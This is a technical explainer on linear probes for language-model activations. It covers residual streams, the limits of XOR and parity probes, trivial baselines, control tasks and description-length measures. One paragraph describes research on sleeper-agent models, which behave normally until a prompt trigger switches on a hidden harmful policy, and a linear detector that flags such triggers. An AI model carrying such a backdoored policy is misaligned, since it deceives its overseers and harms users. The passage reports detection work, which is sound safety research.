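# Linear probes and trivial baselines: how to tell whether a language model computes a feature

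## What does a linear probe tell us about a language model?

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the internal states of a neural network, without changing the network itself. It uses the numbers the network produces while processing an input to predict some property of that input, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. Probes take little compute to train. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count them among the most widely used tools for analysing what networks represent. Probes often score highly, but it is much less clear what a high score means.

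Linear probing took shape in the mid-2010s. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks and compared these classifiers to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. *Probing Classifiers*, a critical survey by Belinkov (2021), found that researchers had taken good scores as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of a network's representations, often without defining those words.

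### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that learn by predicting the next word of a text. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In the sentence "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy.", the vector for "not" starts out the same as in any other sentence. Millière (2024) explains in *Language Models as Models of Language* that older word-embedding models gave each word one vector whatever its context, so two meanings of a homonym had to share it. In a transformer, the vector changes as it passes through a stack of layers.

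Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions and combines it. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, applies a nonlinear transformation to the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, m for the vectors halfway through and n for the vectors that leave it, then, apart from some rescaling,

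m = h + Attention(h)

n = m + MLP(m)

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the model's vector for one token at one layer. In LLaMA-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, an activation in the residual stream has 5,120 numbers.

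Every sentence built like the one about Turin ends in a full stop. The full stop's starting vector is therefore identical in all of them and holds no information about Alice or Turin. If a probe finds such information at that position deeper in the model, attention must have brought it there from earlier tokens.

### Training the probe

Consider three yes/no features of the example: it starts with "Alice", it contains "not", and it is true. The answers are yes, yes and no, since Turin is in Italy. To probe for any one of them, a researcher writes a few thousand sentences on the same pattern, some starting with "Bob", some without "not", with various cities and countries. She runs the model on each sentence, saves the activation at the full stop from one chosen layer, and stores it next to the correct label. Then she fits a logistic regression:

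p = σ(w · h + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, w holds one weight for each number in h, and c is a constant. The product w · h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ converts w · h + c into a probability p that the feature is present. The probe predicts that the feature is present when p exceeds one half, which happens exactly when w · h + c is positive. Geometrically, the probe divides the space of activations with one flat boundary and classifies each sentence by the side its activation falls on.

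Training picks the w and c that minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average over all the sentences of −log p for each "yes" sentence and −log(1 − p) for each "no" sentence. Alain and Bengio had many image classes to predict, so they used the softmax function, which generalises σ to more than two answers. They point out that this fitting problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local solution that is worse than the best one. They also block any signal from the probe back into the network, so that training the probe doesn't change the network.

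The researcher then scores the probe on sentences it was not trained on, because a linear probe with more weights than training examples can almost always separate those examples under any labelling, even a random one. The discussion under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one such set of probes on LLaMA-2-13B. The data were 1,500 plain statements about cities and 1,500 negated ones, with 80% used for training and 20% held out. Each probe therefore had 5,120 weights and only 2,400 training sentences, so a perfect score on the training set would not be evidence that the model represents the labelled feature.

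The way the data is split can distort a probe's score on held-out sentences. Some probes in the same set of experiments scored below 50%, worse than guessing, and the experimenter thought the split was the likely cause. Suppose true and false statements about India are equally common in the full data, but by chance more of the true ones end up in the training part. The held-out part then contains more false ones than true ones, so a probe that has learned to label statements about India as true will be wrong about most of them. Such imbalances are likely in small data sets, so a score a few points above or below chance deserves little weight.

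Restricting the probe to a flat boundary limits what the probe itself can compute. A probe with a nonlinear hidden layer can approximate practically any function if the layer is large enough, so a good score might reflect the probe's own work. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so its score measures how easy a feature is to read by one simple, fixed standard.

### Decodable, computed, used

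Suppose that probes for all three features score 99% on held-out sentences. Three different claims might seem to follow.

A high linear probe score could suggest three things about a language model and the features being probed. The most modest claim is that the features are linearly decodable, which means a linear probe can predict them from the model's activations on held-out data. The score establishes this directly, at least for sentences of the kind tested. The second claim is that the model computed the features, that is, its own processing made them available. The third is that the model uses them, meaning that their encoding in the activations affects the output.

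In the small example, the model needs almost no computation to represent "starts with Alice", because attention only has to carry the identity of the first token to the end of the sentence. Representing "is true" takes some knowledge of where Turin is, combined with the effect of "not". For both features, a 99% score doesn't show whether any later computation depends on them. At the full stop, the model has to predict what comes next, and who made the statement may or may not matter for that. Since layers add to the residual stream without clearing it, an activation can hold what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later layer uses. To find out whether the model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

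We can't tell from a probe's score what a model's predictions depend on, and Belinkov attributes this to the design of the method. The researcher trains the model once, on its own task, and then trains the probe on another task. The probe's score doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

A low score means only that the linear probe found no flat boundary for the property. The representation might still contain the property in a form that takes a nonlinear readout, so early authors were mistaken to treat low scores as proof that it was missing.

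Decodability is enough for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work by MacDiarmid and others on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger in the prompt switches on a hidden harmful policy. The experimenters took the difference between average activations on simple contrasting exchanges, such as answering "yes" or "no" to a question about doing something dangerous, and used it as a linear detector. It separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time. That is a good result for an alarm, but it doesn't explain how the hidden policy works.

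### The text already determines the label

"Computed" is the hardest of the three words to define. It suggests that the network produces new information, which no network can do.

The reason is a theorem, the data-processing inequality. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures how much the uncertainty about X falls once Y is known. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

A language model's activations depend only on the input text, so they cannot hold more information about a label than the text does. As Alain and Bengio write, "New information is never added as we propagate forward in a model."

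Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the activations of BERT, a language model examined in many probing studies, hold exactly as much information as the sentence itself. Their proof assumes only that no two different sentences produce the same activations. This assumption is mild, because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. If it holds, someone could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so the activations cannot hold less information than the sentence either. By this measure, it is senseless to ask how much information about syntax BERT adds to a sentence, because the answer is always none.

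In the running example, the label is a fixed function of the text, even though "The city of Turin is not in Italy" doesn't say where Turin is. The same sentence always gets the same label, so a large enough lookup table could map sentences to labels without any network. The knowledge of geography in the model's weights provides a way to get from the sentence to the label, but mutual information does not measure how long or difficult that process is.

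A linear probe tells us whether information in a model is easy to read, as well as whether it is present. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a hex dump of the same image file. The hex dump holds at least as much information, but a person in danger could recognize the lion in time only from the photograph. They also trained linear probes to name the object in a picture from the layers of ResNet-50, an image network. The probe was wrong 94% of the time after the first block of layers and 31% of the time after the sixteenth. Information about the object could only have stayed the same or decreased between those blocks, so the error fell because the information became easier to read.

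Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much BERT's activations reveal about parts of speech in eleven languages, and compared this with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its activations identify each word. But it beat fastText in only five of the languages, because a probe trained on limited data never extracts all the information. Although they set out to measure information, they concluded that research on probing should focus on how easily it can be extracted.

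Here, a language model computes a feature if its learned nonlinear processing makes the feature easier to decode linearly than it is from a baseline without that processing. The starting vector of the full stop is a poor baseline because it is the same in every sentence. Compared with that vector, the model would seem to compute "starts with Alice" even if attention had only copied the first token's information to the full stop. The baseline must instead be what a simple readout can get from the whole sentence, or from an untrained network.

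### Accuracy that comes free

Belinkov gives the example of a hypothetical probe that scores 87.8. Whether that is high depends on the trivial baseline, the score reachable without the computation the probe is meant to reveal. This baseline accuracy has three sources.

A linear probe's accuracy can come from the probe itself. With thousands of weights, the probe can memorise which label each word had in training and score well when those words appear again. Researchers test for this by training the probe on random labels.

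A probe can also succeed because the feature is easy to read from the input. A program that searches for the word "not" can always tell whether a text contains it. Parts of speech are nearly as easy. In the English data of Pimentel and colleagues, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Static fastText vectors reduced it to 0.39 bits and BERT reduced it to 0.23, so most of a BERT probe's score here would come from the word's identity.

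The remaining source is simpler features that are already decodable. We can treat "starts with Alice" (a) and "contains not" (b) as basic features. A derived feature is a Boolean function of basic features, such as "a and b", "a or b", or the exclusive or (XOR), written a⊕b, which is true when exactly one of a and b is true. The researcher chooses which features to call basic, and the model may not divide them the same way. For example, "is true" can be written as the XOR of "names the right country" and "contains not". One participant in the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* argued that an XOR that is very useful to a model is better thought of as basic.

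If a and b each have their own direction in the activations, a linear probe can compute some derived features even if the model doesn't. Suppose the probe adds the two features, counting each as 1 when present and 0 when absent. A threshold at 1.5 gives "a and b", and a threshold at 0.5 gives "a or b". No threshold gives a⊕b, because the answer has to be "yes" at a sum of 1 and "no" at both 0 and 2. But a probe that answers "a or b" is right for three of the four combinations, or 75% of the time when all four are equally common. It is wrong only when both features are present, as in the sentence about Turin, which has both "Alice" and "not".

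## How well can a probe score on XOR when the model has not computed it?

A threshold on the plain sum of a and b fails on XOR, but a linear probe can also weight the two features differently, and either weight can be negative. To rule out every such probe, we can treat each combination of a and b as a corner of a square and mark the corners where a function is true with filled circles:

```
         AND            OR            XOR

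b = 1    ○   ●         ●   ●         ●   ○
b = 0    ○   ○         ○   ●         ○   ●
       a=0  a=1      a=0  a=1      a=0  a=1
```

When a probe's only inputs are a and b, its flat boundary is a straight line through the square. The line a + b = 1.5 cuts off the top right corner for AND, and the line a + b = 0.5 cuts off the bottom left corner for OR. For XOR, the filled circles lie on one diagonal and the empty circles on the other.

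Suppose that some line did separate them. The probe would predict "true" when ua + vb + c > 0, for some weights u and v and a constant c. The four corners then require:

- (0,0) is false: c ≤ 0
- (1,0) is true: u + c > 0
- (0,1) is true: v + c > 0
- (1,1) is false: u + v + c ≤ 0

Adding the two middle inequalities gives u + v + 2c > 0, but adding the first and last gives u + v + 2c ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no such line exists.

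The proof also applies to a real activation with thousands of numbers. If the activation is a fixed vector, plus a vector p when a is present, plus a vector q when b is present, then a probe with weights w computes exactly ua + vb + c, where u = w · p and v = w · q. The directions p and q don't have to be perpendicular.

There are 16 Boolean functions of two variables, because each of the four corners can be true or false. A line can produce 14 of them: the two constant functions, a, b and their negations, and the eight functions that single out one corner. It cannot produce XOR or its negation.

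Functions that a flat boundary can separate quickly become rare as the number of variables grows. They make up 104 of the 256 functions of three variables, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four, which is under 3%. One measure of how far a function is from being separable is its threshold degree, the lowest degree of a polynomial whose sign matches the function everywhere. A linear probe is a polynomial of degree one, and XOR has threshold degree two because it needs the product ab. Anthony (2026) proved in *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* that nearly all functions of n variables have a threshold degree of about n/2. So when a linear probe reads off a complicated combination of many simple features, the combination is unlikely to be readable just because the features are.

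### The OR baseline

A line can get any three of the four corners right, but not all four. The probe "a or b" is wrong only at (1,1), "not both" only at (0,0), "a and not b" only at (0,1), and "b and not a" only at (1,0), so each scores 75% when the four combinations are equally common. Kane and Williams (2015), in *Super-Linear Gate and Super-Quadratic Wire Lower Bounds*, credit this 75% limit to Minsky and Papert's work of 1969.

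In an unbalanced data set, the best probe gives up whichever combination is rarest. If p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁ are the shares of the four combinations, then

best score = 1 − min(p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁, p₁₁)

Suppose half the sentences start with "Alice" and a fifth contain "not", independently of each other. Then 40% have neither, 40% have only "Alice", 10% have only "not" and 10% have both. XOR is true for exactly half the sentences, so the labels are balanced and a constant guess scores 50%. But a probe that predicts true whenever a sentence has at least one of the two features scores 90%, since it fails only on the 10% that have both. A researcher who checked only that the XOR labels were balanced, and who compared her result with 75%, could mistake a score of 88% for evidence that the model computes XOR.

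One remedy is to compute the accuracy separately for each of the four combinations and average the four numbers. The probe "a or b" scores 100%, 100%, 100% and 0%, which averages to 75% however common each combination is. The four accuracies are also worth reporting individually, because three high scores and one near zero are the characteristic pattern of this baseline.

The formula gives a ceiling on accuracy, but a probe can score below it because the fit with the lowest cross-entropy doesn't always make the fewest errors. When the four combinations of a and b are equally common, XOR is uncorrelated with a and with b, so the best fit gives both features a weight of zero and assigns every sentence a probability of one half. In the example with "Alice" and "not", logistic regression would predict a alone and score 80%, ten points below the ceiling. Fitting a second logistic regression to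 the true values of a and b is therefore a poor way to find the baseline, which can be calculated directly from the shares of the four combinations.

### Parity, the XOR of more than two features

Parity extends XOR to any number of features and is true when an odd number of them are present. The best score a linear probe can get is 6/8 for three features and 11/16 for four. Both scores can be derived by considering two features at a time.

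The eight combinations of three features are the corners of a cube. Each of its six faces fixes one feature and leaves the other two free, so parity on each face is either XOR or its negation. A linear probe's flat boundary either crosses a face in a line or misses it, so the probe gets at least one corner of every face wrong. Since each corner belongs to only three faces, the probe must get at least two corners wrong. A probe that predicts odd parity when at most one feature is present makes exactly two errors, when none are present and when all three are. The best possible accuracy over the eight combinations is therefore 6/8, or 75%, the same as for two features.

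Four features have 16 combinations, or corners, and 24 square faces, because there are six ways to choose the two features that vary and four ways to fix the other two. Each corner belongs to six faces, so covering all 24 faces takes at least 24/6 = 4 wrong corners. Four would be enough only if no two of them shared a face. Two corners share a face when they differ in at most two features, so every pair of the four would have to differ in at least three.

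Even three corners cannot all differ from one another in at least three features. Each feature has only two values, so at most two of the three pairs can differ on it. Four features therefore give at most eight differences, but three pairs with three differences each would need nine. So every linear probe gets at least five corners wrong. The rule "at most one is present" again reaches this limit. It fails on the combination with no features and the four with exactly three, so it scores 11/16, or about 69%.

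For n balanced features, a threshold in the middle of the count scores

1/2 + C(n − 1, ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n and the brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With ten features this gives 62%. Aspnes, Beigel and colleagues (1994), in *The Expressive Power of Voting Polynomials*, proved tight bounds on how well a perceptron, an early form of linear classifier, can approximate parity. The free part of the score shrinks slowly, roughly as one over the square root of n, so a probe for the parity of ten features that scores 60% has still shown nothing.

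### A third direction makes every function of a and b decodable

The 75% limit holds because the four combinations lie in a flat plane. Suppose that the activation also has a third direction, independent of the other two, that carries "a and b". With features counted as 0 or 1, this is the product ab, and

a⊕b = a + b − 2ab

The right-hand side equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 at the four corners, so a probe with weights of 1, 1 and −2 on the three directions and a threshold of 0.5 always gets XOR right. In the running example, a direction that is active only in sentences with both "Alice" and "not" would be enough.

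The same direction makes all 16 functions decodable. Any function f of a and b can be written as

f(a,b) = f(0,0) + [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]a + [f(0,1) − f(0,0)]b + [f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)]ab

The last bracket measures the interaction between a and b, the part of f that can't be written as a contribution from a plus a contribution from b. It equals 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. Geometrically, the third direction lifts one corner of the square out of the plane, so the four points become the corners of a tetrahedron. A flat boundary can separate those corners into any two groups.

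The third direction can carry any function of a and b whose interaction isn't zero, not just AND. A probe can combine that function with a and b to recover ab, and then every other function of a and b. A model that stored OR along its own direction would therefore yield a perfect probe for XOR, as would a model that stored XOR itself. When XOR probes on LLaMA-2-13B score close to 100%, the scores show that the activations contain some nonlinear function of a and b, but not which function the model computed or whether it computed XOR.

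The third direction can also be very weak. Suppose it carries the product ab multiplied by a small number ε, plus random noise, while a and b are clean. A large probe weight can make up for a small ε, so only the ratio of the noise to ε matters. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one tenth of ε, a suitable probe misclassifies only about 0.6% of sentences, however small ε is. A probe can therefore score almost perfectly when the model contains only a faint trace of the interaction, perhaps as a side effect of some other computation.

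The interaction may also come from the data set. If sentences with exactly one of "Alice" and "not" mentioned Chinese cities more often than the others, a direction for "mentions China" would help an XOR probe, even though the model had not combined the two features. Writing every sentence in all four versions (each name, with and without "not") prevents this.

### How far above 75% is far enough?

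A test set is a sample, so even a probe that computes nothing beyond "a or b" will sometimes land above its baseline. If its true accuracy is p and the test set has N independent items, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/N). The LLaMA-2-13B probes had 600 held-out sentences, so at p = 0.75 the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 600) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 percentage points. A score of 77% is only 1.1 standard errors above the baseline. A probe with a true accuracy of 75% would score that high about one time in seven, so 77% proves nothing. Even a single probe chosen in advance would need roughly 78.5% to be two standard errors clear.

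Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best one, which makes lucky scores more likely. If the scores at 40 layers were independent, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one baseline probe reached 79%. The real chance is smaller, because the probes are tested on the same sentences and scores from neighbouring layers tend to move together, but it is still well above the chance for one layer. It is safer to choose the layer on one set of sentences and report its score on another. Quadrupling the test set to 2,400 items also helps, because it halves the standard error to about 0.9 points.

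Some of the sampling error comes from the split, because a random 600 sentences will rarely contain exactly 150 of each combination. Splitting each of the four combinations separately removes this part of the error, and a clean "a or b" probe would then score exactly 75%.

### When a and b are not simple switches

So far each combination of a and b has been a single point, but real activations scatter because the sentences differ in many other ways. The 75% ceiling still holds if the combinations are equally common and the scatter has the same distribution around each of the four points. The highest and lowest of the probe's four average outputs always belong to opposite corners of the square, which have the same XOR label. The probe has to trade accuracy on one against accuracy on the other, and scatter can only lower its best overall score.

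But some features are thresholds on a continuous quantity. In the forum discussion of the XOR experiments, one participant took two independent quantities x and y, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and defined a as x > 0.5 and b as y > 0.5. A linear probe can decode each feature perfectly, but no straight line separates the top right quarter of the square, where "a and b" is true, from the rest. The best diagonal cut, x + y = 4/3, classifies 11/12 of the points correctly. The experimenter had written that a model which linearly represents a and b automatically represents "a and b" too, and he accepted this as a counterexample. He suggested limiting the claim to features whose values cluster tightly compared with the distance between the clusters.

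For XOR, the best diagonal cut in this example scores only two thirds, so 75% is too high a baseline and the comparison errs on the cautious side. If x and y depend on each other, the error can go the other way. Suppose the four combinations sit at these points:

| a | b | x | y | x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 |

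Cut-offs at 0.5 still give a and b, and the line x + y = 1.25 now separates XOR perfectly without a third direction. However, "a AND b" is no longer decodable, because its point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Another participant in the discussion noticed that losing some function is unavoidable, because a line can produce at most 14 of the 16 functions wherever the four points lie in a plane.

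Suppose that x is how positive a film review is and y is how formal it is, and that reviews that are both tend to be only mildly positive and mildly formal. A linear probe could then classify "positive XOR formal" perfectly even if the model represented only x and y, each along its own direction. The interaction would come from how reviewers write and where the researcher placed the cut-offs. Before comparing the probe's accuracy with 75%, she should plot x and y for the four groups and check whether their centres form a parallelogram and their spreads match.

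## Could the probe itself have learned the task?

A linear probe can't compute XOR from a and b, but it can memorise. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings a linear classifier can fit. Take N points and a classifier with D adjustable numbers, counting the constant. Suppose the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three of them lie on one line. There are 2ᴺ ways to give each point one of two labels, and the classifier can fit exactly

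2 × [C(N − 1, 0) + C(N − 1, 1) + … + C(N − 1, D − 1)]

of them. For the four corners of the square, N = 4 and D = 3, so the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. These are the 14 Boolean functions that a line can produce.

When N is no larger than D, the sum comes to 2ᴺ, so the classifier can fit every labelling. For the probes on LLaMA-2-13B, D is 5,121, well above their 2,400 training sentences. The share of labellings the classifier can fit falls to one half only at N = 2D, or 10,242 sentences. Real activations may not be in general position, because sentences written on one template differ in only a few ways. If the activations spanned just 1,000 dimensions, the classifier would still be guaranteed to fit every labelling of up to 1,001 sentences.

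A probe that has only memorized its training sentences will score poorly on held-out ones, but a probe that has memorized individual words can still score well if the held-out sentences reuse them. Suppose the label is "mentions a European city". If attention carries the city's identity to the full stop, where the probe reads it, the probe can learn the right answer for each city separately. It can then correctly label a held-out sentence that mentions Turin because Turin appeared in training, even if the model never grouped the European cities together.

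The simplest defence is to hold out whole cities from the probe's training data. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took the same precaution with chains of written-out reasoning in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. Because a model's activations within one chain are very similar, they split their data by question and never tested a probe on a chain from its training data. Such a split is harder when the probe has to classify individual words, because most of the words in any text are common ones that appear in both the training and test data.

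### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by giving it a task that it can solve in no other way. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from recurrent networks, and with part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags such as "singular noun". Their procedure has four steps:

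1. List every word type, meaning every distinct word, in the data.
2. Draw a tag at random for each type, with common tags drawn more often. "City" might become a preposition.
3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on these labels and score it on held-out sentences.

The random tags have no connection to grammar, so the probe has to identify each word and recall the tag that goes with it. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

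selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Three of their probes on ELMo's first layer tagged equally well but differed greatly in selectivity:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved real tagging by a tenth of a point and random tagging by more than 21 points. The probe with this layer had about a million weights, compared with some 46,000 for the linear probe, so it had far more room to store arbitrary facts about words. Researchers at the time mostly restrained such probes with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout did not reliably make the probes more selective, but using fewer units or fewer training sentences did.

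Even the linear probe correctly predicted the random tags of 71% of words. So a score of 70% from a linear tagging probe would have been no evidence about grammar, even though it is far higher than guessing among 45 tags would achieve.

### What the control score depends on

Researchers still use control tasks on current models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense. In Llama-3-8B, a linear probe scored 91.2% at the start of the model, with a selectivity of 4.1 points, and 97.4% halfway through the layers, with a selectivity of 48.2 points.

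Most of the gain in selectivity between the start and the middle came from the control task getting harder. Subtracting selectivity from real accuracy gives control accuracy, which fell by about 38 points, from 87.1% at the start to 49.2% in the middle, while real accuracy rose by only about 6. The identity of the word had become harder to read from the activation, so the gain in selectivity doesn't show that the model represents inflection far better in the middle.

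Hewitt and Liang had found the same effect in ELMo. Their linear probe's tagging accuracy was slightly lower on the second layer than on the first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. They suggested that the probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identities are easier to read there.

The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the model to do the task. It scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look unselective, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe. A representation that clearly identifies words already contains most of the information the control task requires.

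Selectivity is still useful within a single layer. Halfway through Llama-3-8B, a linear probe trained to memorise arbitrary labels for words scored only 49%, so memorising words is unlikely to explain a score of 97%. Selectivity is much less useful for ranking layers by how well they represent a feature.

Selectivity can also mislead when the word alone determines the label. "Walked" belongs to "walk" in every sentence, so a probe can learn lexemes largely by learning an answer for each word, just as it does in the control task. Li and Subramani found that at the start of Llama-3-8B, lexeme accuracy was 86.4% but selectivity was −0.3 points. They attribute such high early accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But a layer that identified every word perfectly would also give a selectivity near zero, so this result doesn't show that lexical information is missing.

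### New words and whole sentences

A probe can't recall a random tag for a word it never saw in training. As Hewitt and Liang note, this limits the control score to the share of test words that also occur in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. The real task has no such limit, because the probe can often tag a new word from its ending or context. If a tenth of the test words are new, this difference alone can add up to about ten points of selectivity. If every test word is new, the control score drops to chance and selectivity is the real score minus chance.

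Control tasks based on word types can fail for probes on whole sentences. In the example with Alice and Turin, the probe always reads the full stop, so every sentence would get the same control label. Researchers often shuffle the labels between sentences instead, but if no sentence appears twice, the control probe has no memorized labels to reuse and scores about 50%. A better control for "mentions a European city" would give each city a random label, because cities recur across sentences.

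Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, shuffled labels in this way for a probe that separates yes/no questions from questions such as "When are you coming?". They also divided the difference between real and control accuracy by the control accuracy. Unlike plain selectivity, this normalised version can exceed the real accuracy. For Japanese, the probe's accuracy was 82.6% and its normalised selectivity was 1.07, which implies a control accuracy of about 40%. The two kinds of question were almost equally common, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The control probably scored lower because of sampling error in a small test set. With a control accuracy of 50%, the same probe would have had a normalised selectivity of 0.65.

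### Measuring the effort as well as the score

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one has found a simple rule and the other has memorised thousands of cases. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed a measure that distinguishes them. It is the number of bits a sender needs to transmit the labels to a receiver when both have all the activations but only the sender has the labels. If the labels are easy to predict from the activations, a short message is enough.

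In the version that they call the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. Nobody has a trained probe at first, so each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and only 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. They retrain after every block. With t₁ labels in the first block and S blocks in all, the total length is

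L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1), summed over i = 1, …, S − 1

where pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that a probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the correct labels in the next block.

Suppose that there are 1,600 sentences and two tasks. One label is "contains not", and the other is a random label for each city. The costs per label might fall like this:

| Labels already sent | Labels in next block | Bits per label, "contains not" | Bits per label, random by city |
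|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

By the last block both probes predict equally well, and their final accuracies could be identical. But sending the "contains not" labels takes 310 bits in total, while sending the random labels takes 700, because the random-label probe had to see most of the cities before it could predict anything. Sending the labels without any probe would take 1,600 bits.

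Voita and Titov found that accuracy and code length disagreed for ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context. A probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on real part-of-speech tags and 96.3% on random ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the real tags took only 173 kilobits to send, compared with 302 for the random tags. Of the ten probe sizes tested, eight gave higher accuracy on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags.

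They also tried the variational code, which includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights. Training then removes hidden units that add more bits than they save. On the same layer, the probe for real tags kept 33 and 49 units in its two hidden layers, and the probe for random tags kept 214 and 137. The two codes gave similar lengths, although one adds length for a larger probe and the other for a probe that needs more data.

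### Selectivity on XOR

A probe that predicts "a or b" scores 75% on a balanced XOR. If the researcher shuffles the labels between sentences, the control probe scores about 50%. The probe's selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 25 points. That is almost as much as Hewitt and Liang's linear probe had on part-of-speech tags, even though the model has not computed the XOR. In the unbalanced example where "a or b" scores 90%, selectivity reaches 40 points.

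Barez and colleagues give the usual interpretation of selectivity, that a high value shows the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". XOR is a counterexample. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to everything in the sentence, including a and b, so the control score measures how well a probe does when a and b can't help it. The researcher needs to know how well a probe does given only a and b.

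A control modelled more closely on Hewitt and Liang's would treat the four combinations of a and b as the "types" and give each one a random label. A linear probe can fit 14 of the 16 possible labellings perfectly and gets 75% on the other two, so the average control score is about 97%. The XOR probe would have a selectivity of −22 points. If the model did contain an interaction between a and b, the probe could fit all 16 labellings, including XOR, equally well, and selectivity would be zero. So this control never gives a positive result for XOR, whether or not the model computes it.

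Description length does better on balanced data. The logistic regression with the lowest cross-entropy gives every sentence a probability of one half, so each XOR label takes a full bit to encode, as it would without the probe. A code clearly shorter than one bit per label would be evidence of an interaction, provided that a and b are each represented by exactly two values. This advantage disappears when the data are unbalanced. In the example with "Alice" and "not", predicting XOR from a alone shortens the code to 0.72 bits per label.

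Here the researcher can find the right baseline by fitting a logistic regression to the true values of a and b. The regression finds the lowest cross-entropy, but not necessarily the best accuracy.

### How complex should a probe be?

Hewitt and Liang argued that if the activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them, so its success reveals little about the model. They recommended choosing probes that score high on the real task and low on the control task. In practice, these tend to be small or linear.

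Pimentel and colleagues took the opposite view: a researcher should always use the most accurate probe available. Their argument follows from treating probing as a way to measure information. If T is the label and R the activation, any probe q gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activation, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's cross-entropy. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy, which moves the right-hand side closer to the true value. A weak probe only underestimates the information. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

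They also objected that control tasks don't resemble real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. A lookup table with no trained weights solves such a task as well as anything can, by returning the stored tag for known words and the most common tag for new ones. If 3% of test words are new and the most common tag is wrong for 85% of them, the table scores about 97.5%. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. They asked why memorising should count against a probe when learning words is a large part of knowing a language.

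In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", Hewitt and Liang's probe with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" as a plural name, a mistake their linear probe made less often. They suspected that the larger probe had combined two separate cues, a plural ending and a proper name, into a category that the model may not have had. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the larger probe made fewer errors overall, so relying on it should lead to fewer wrong conclusions about the model.

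Their argument holds if the question is how much information the activations contain. But they also proved that the activations contain exactly as much information as the sentence, and they granted that simple probes may show whether that information is arranged so that later processing can easily use it. Hewitt and Liang, in turn, accepted that finding some information about sentence structure requires a nonlinear probe.

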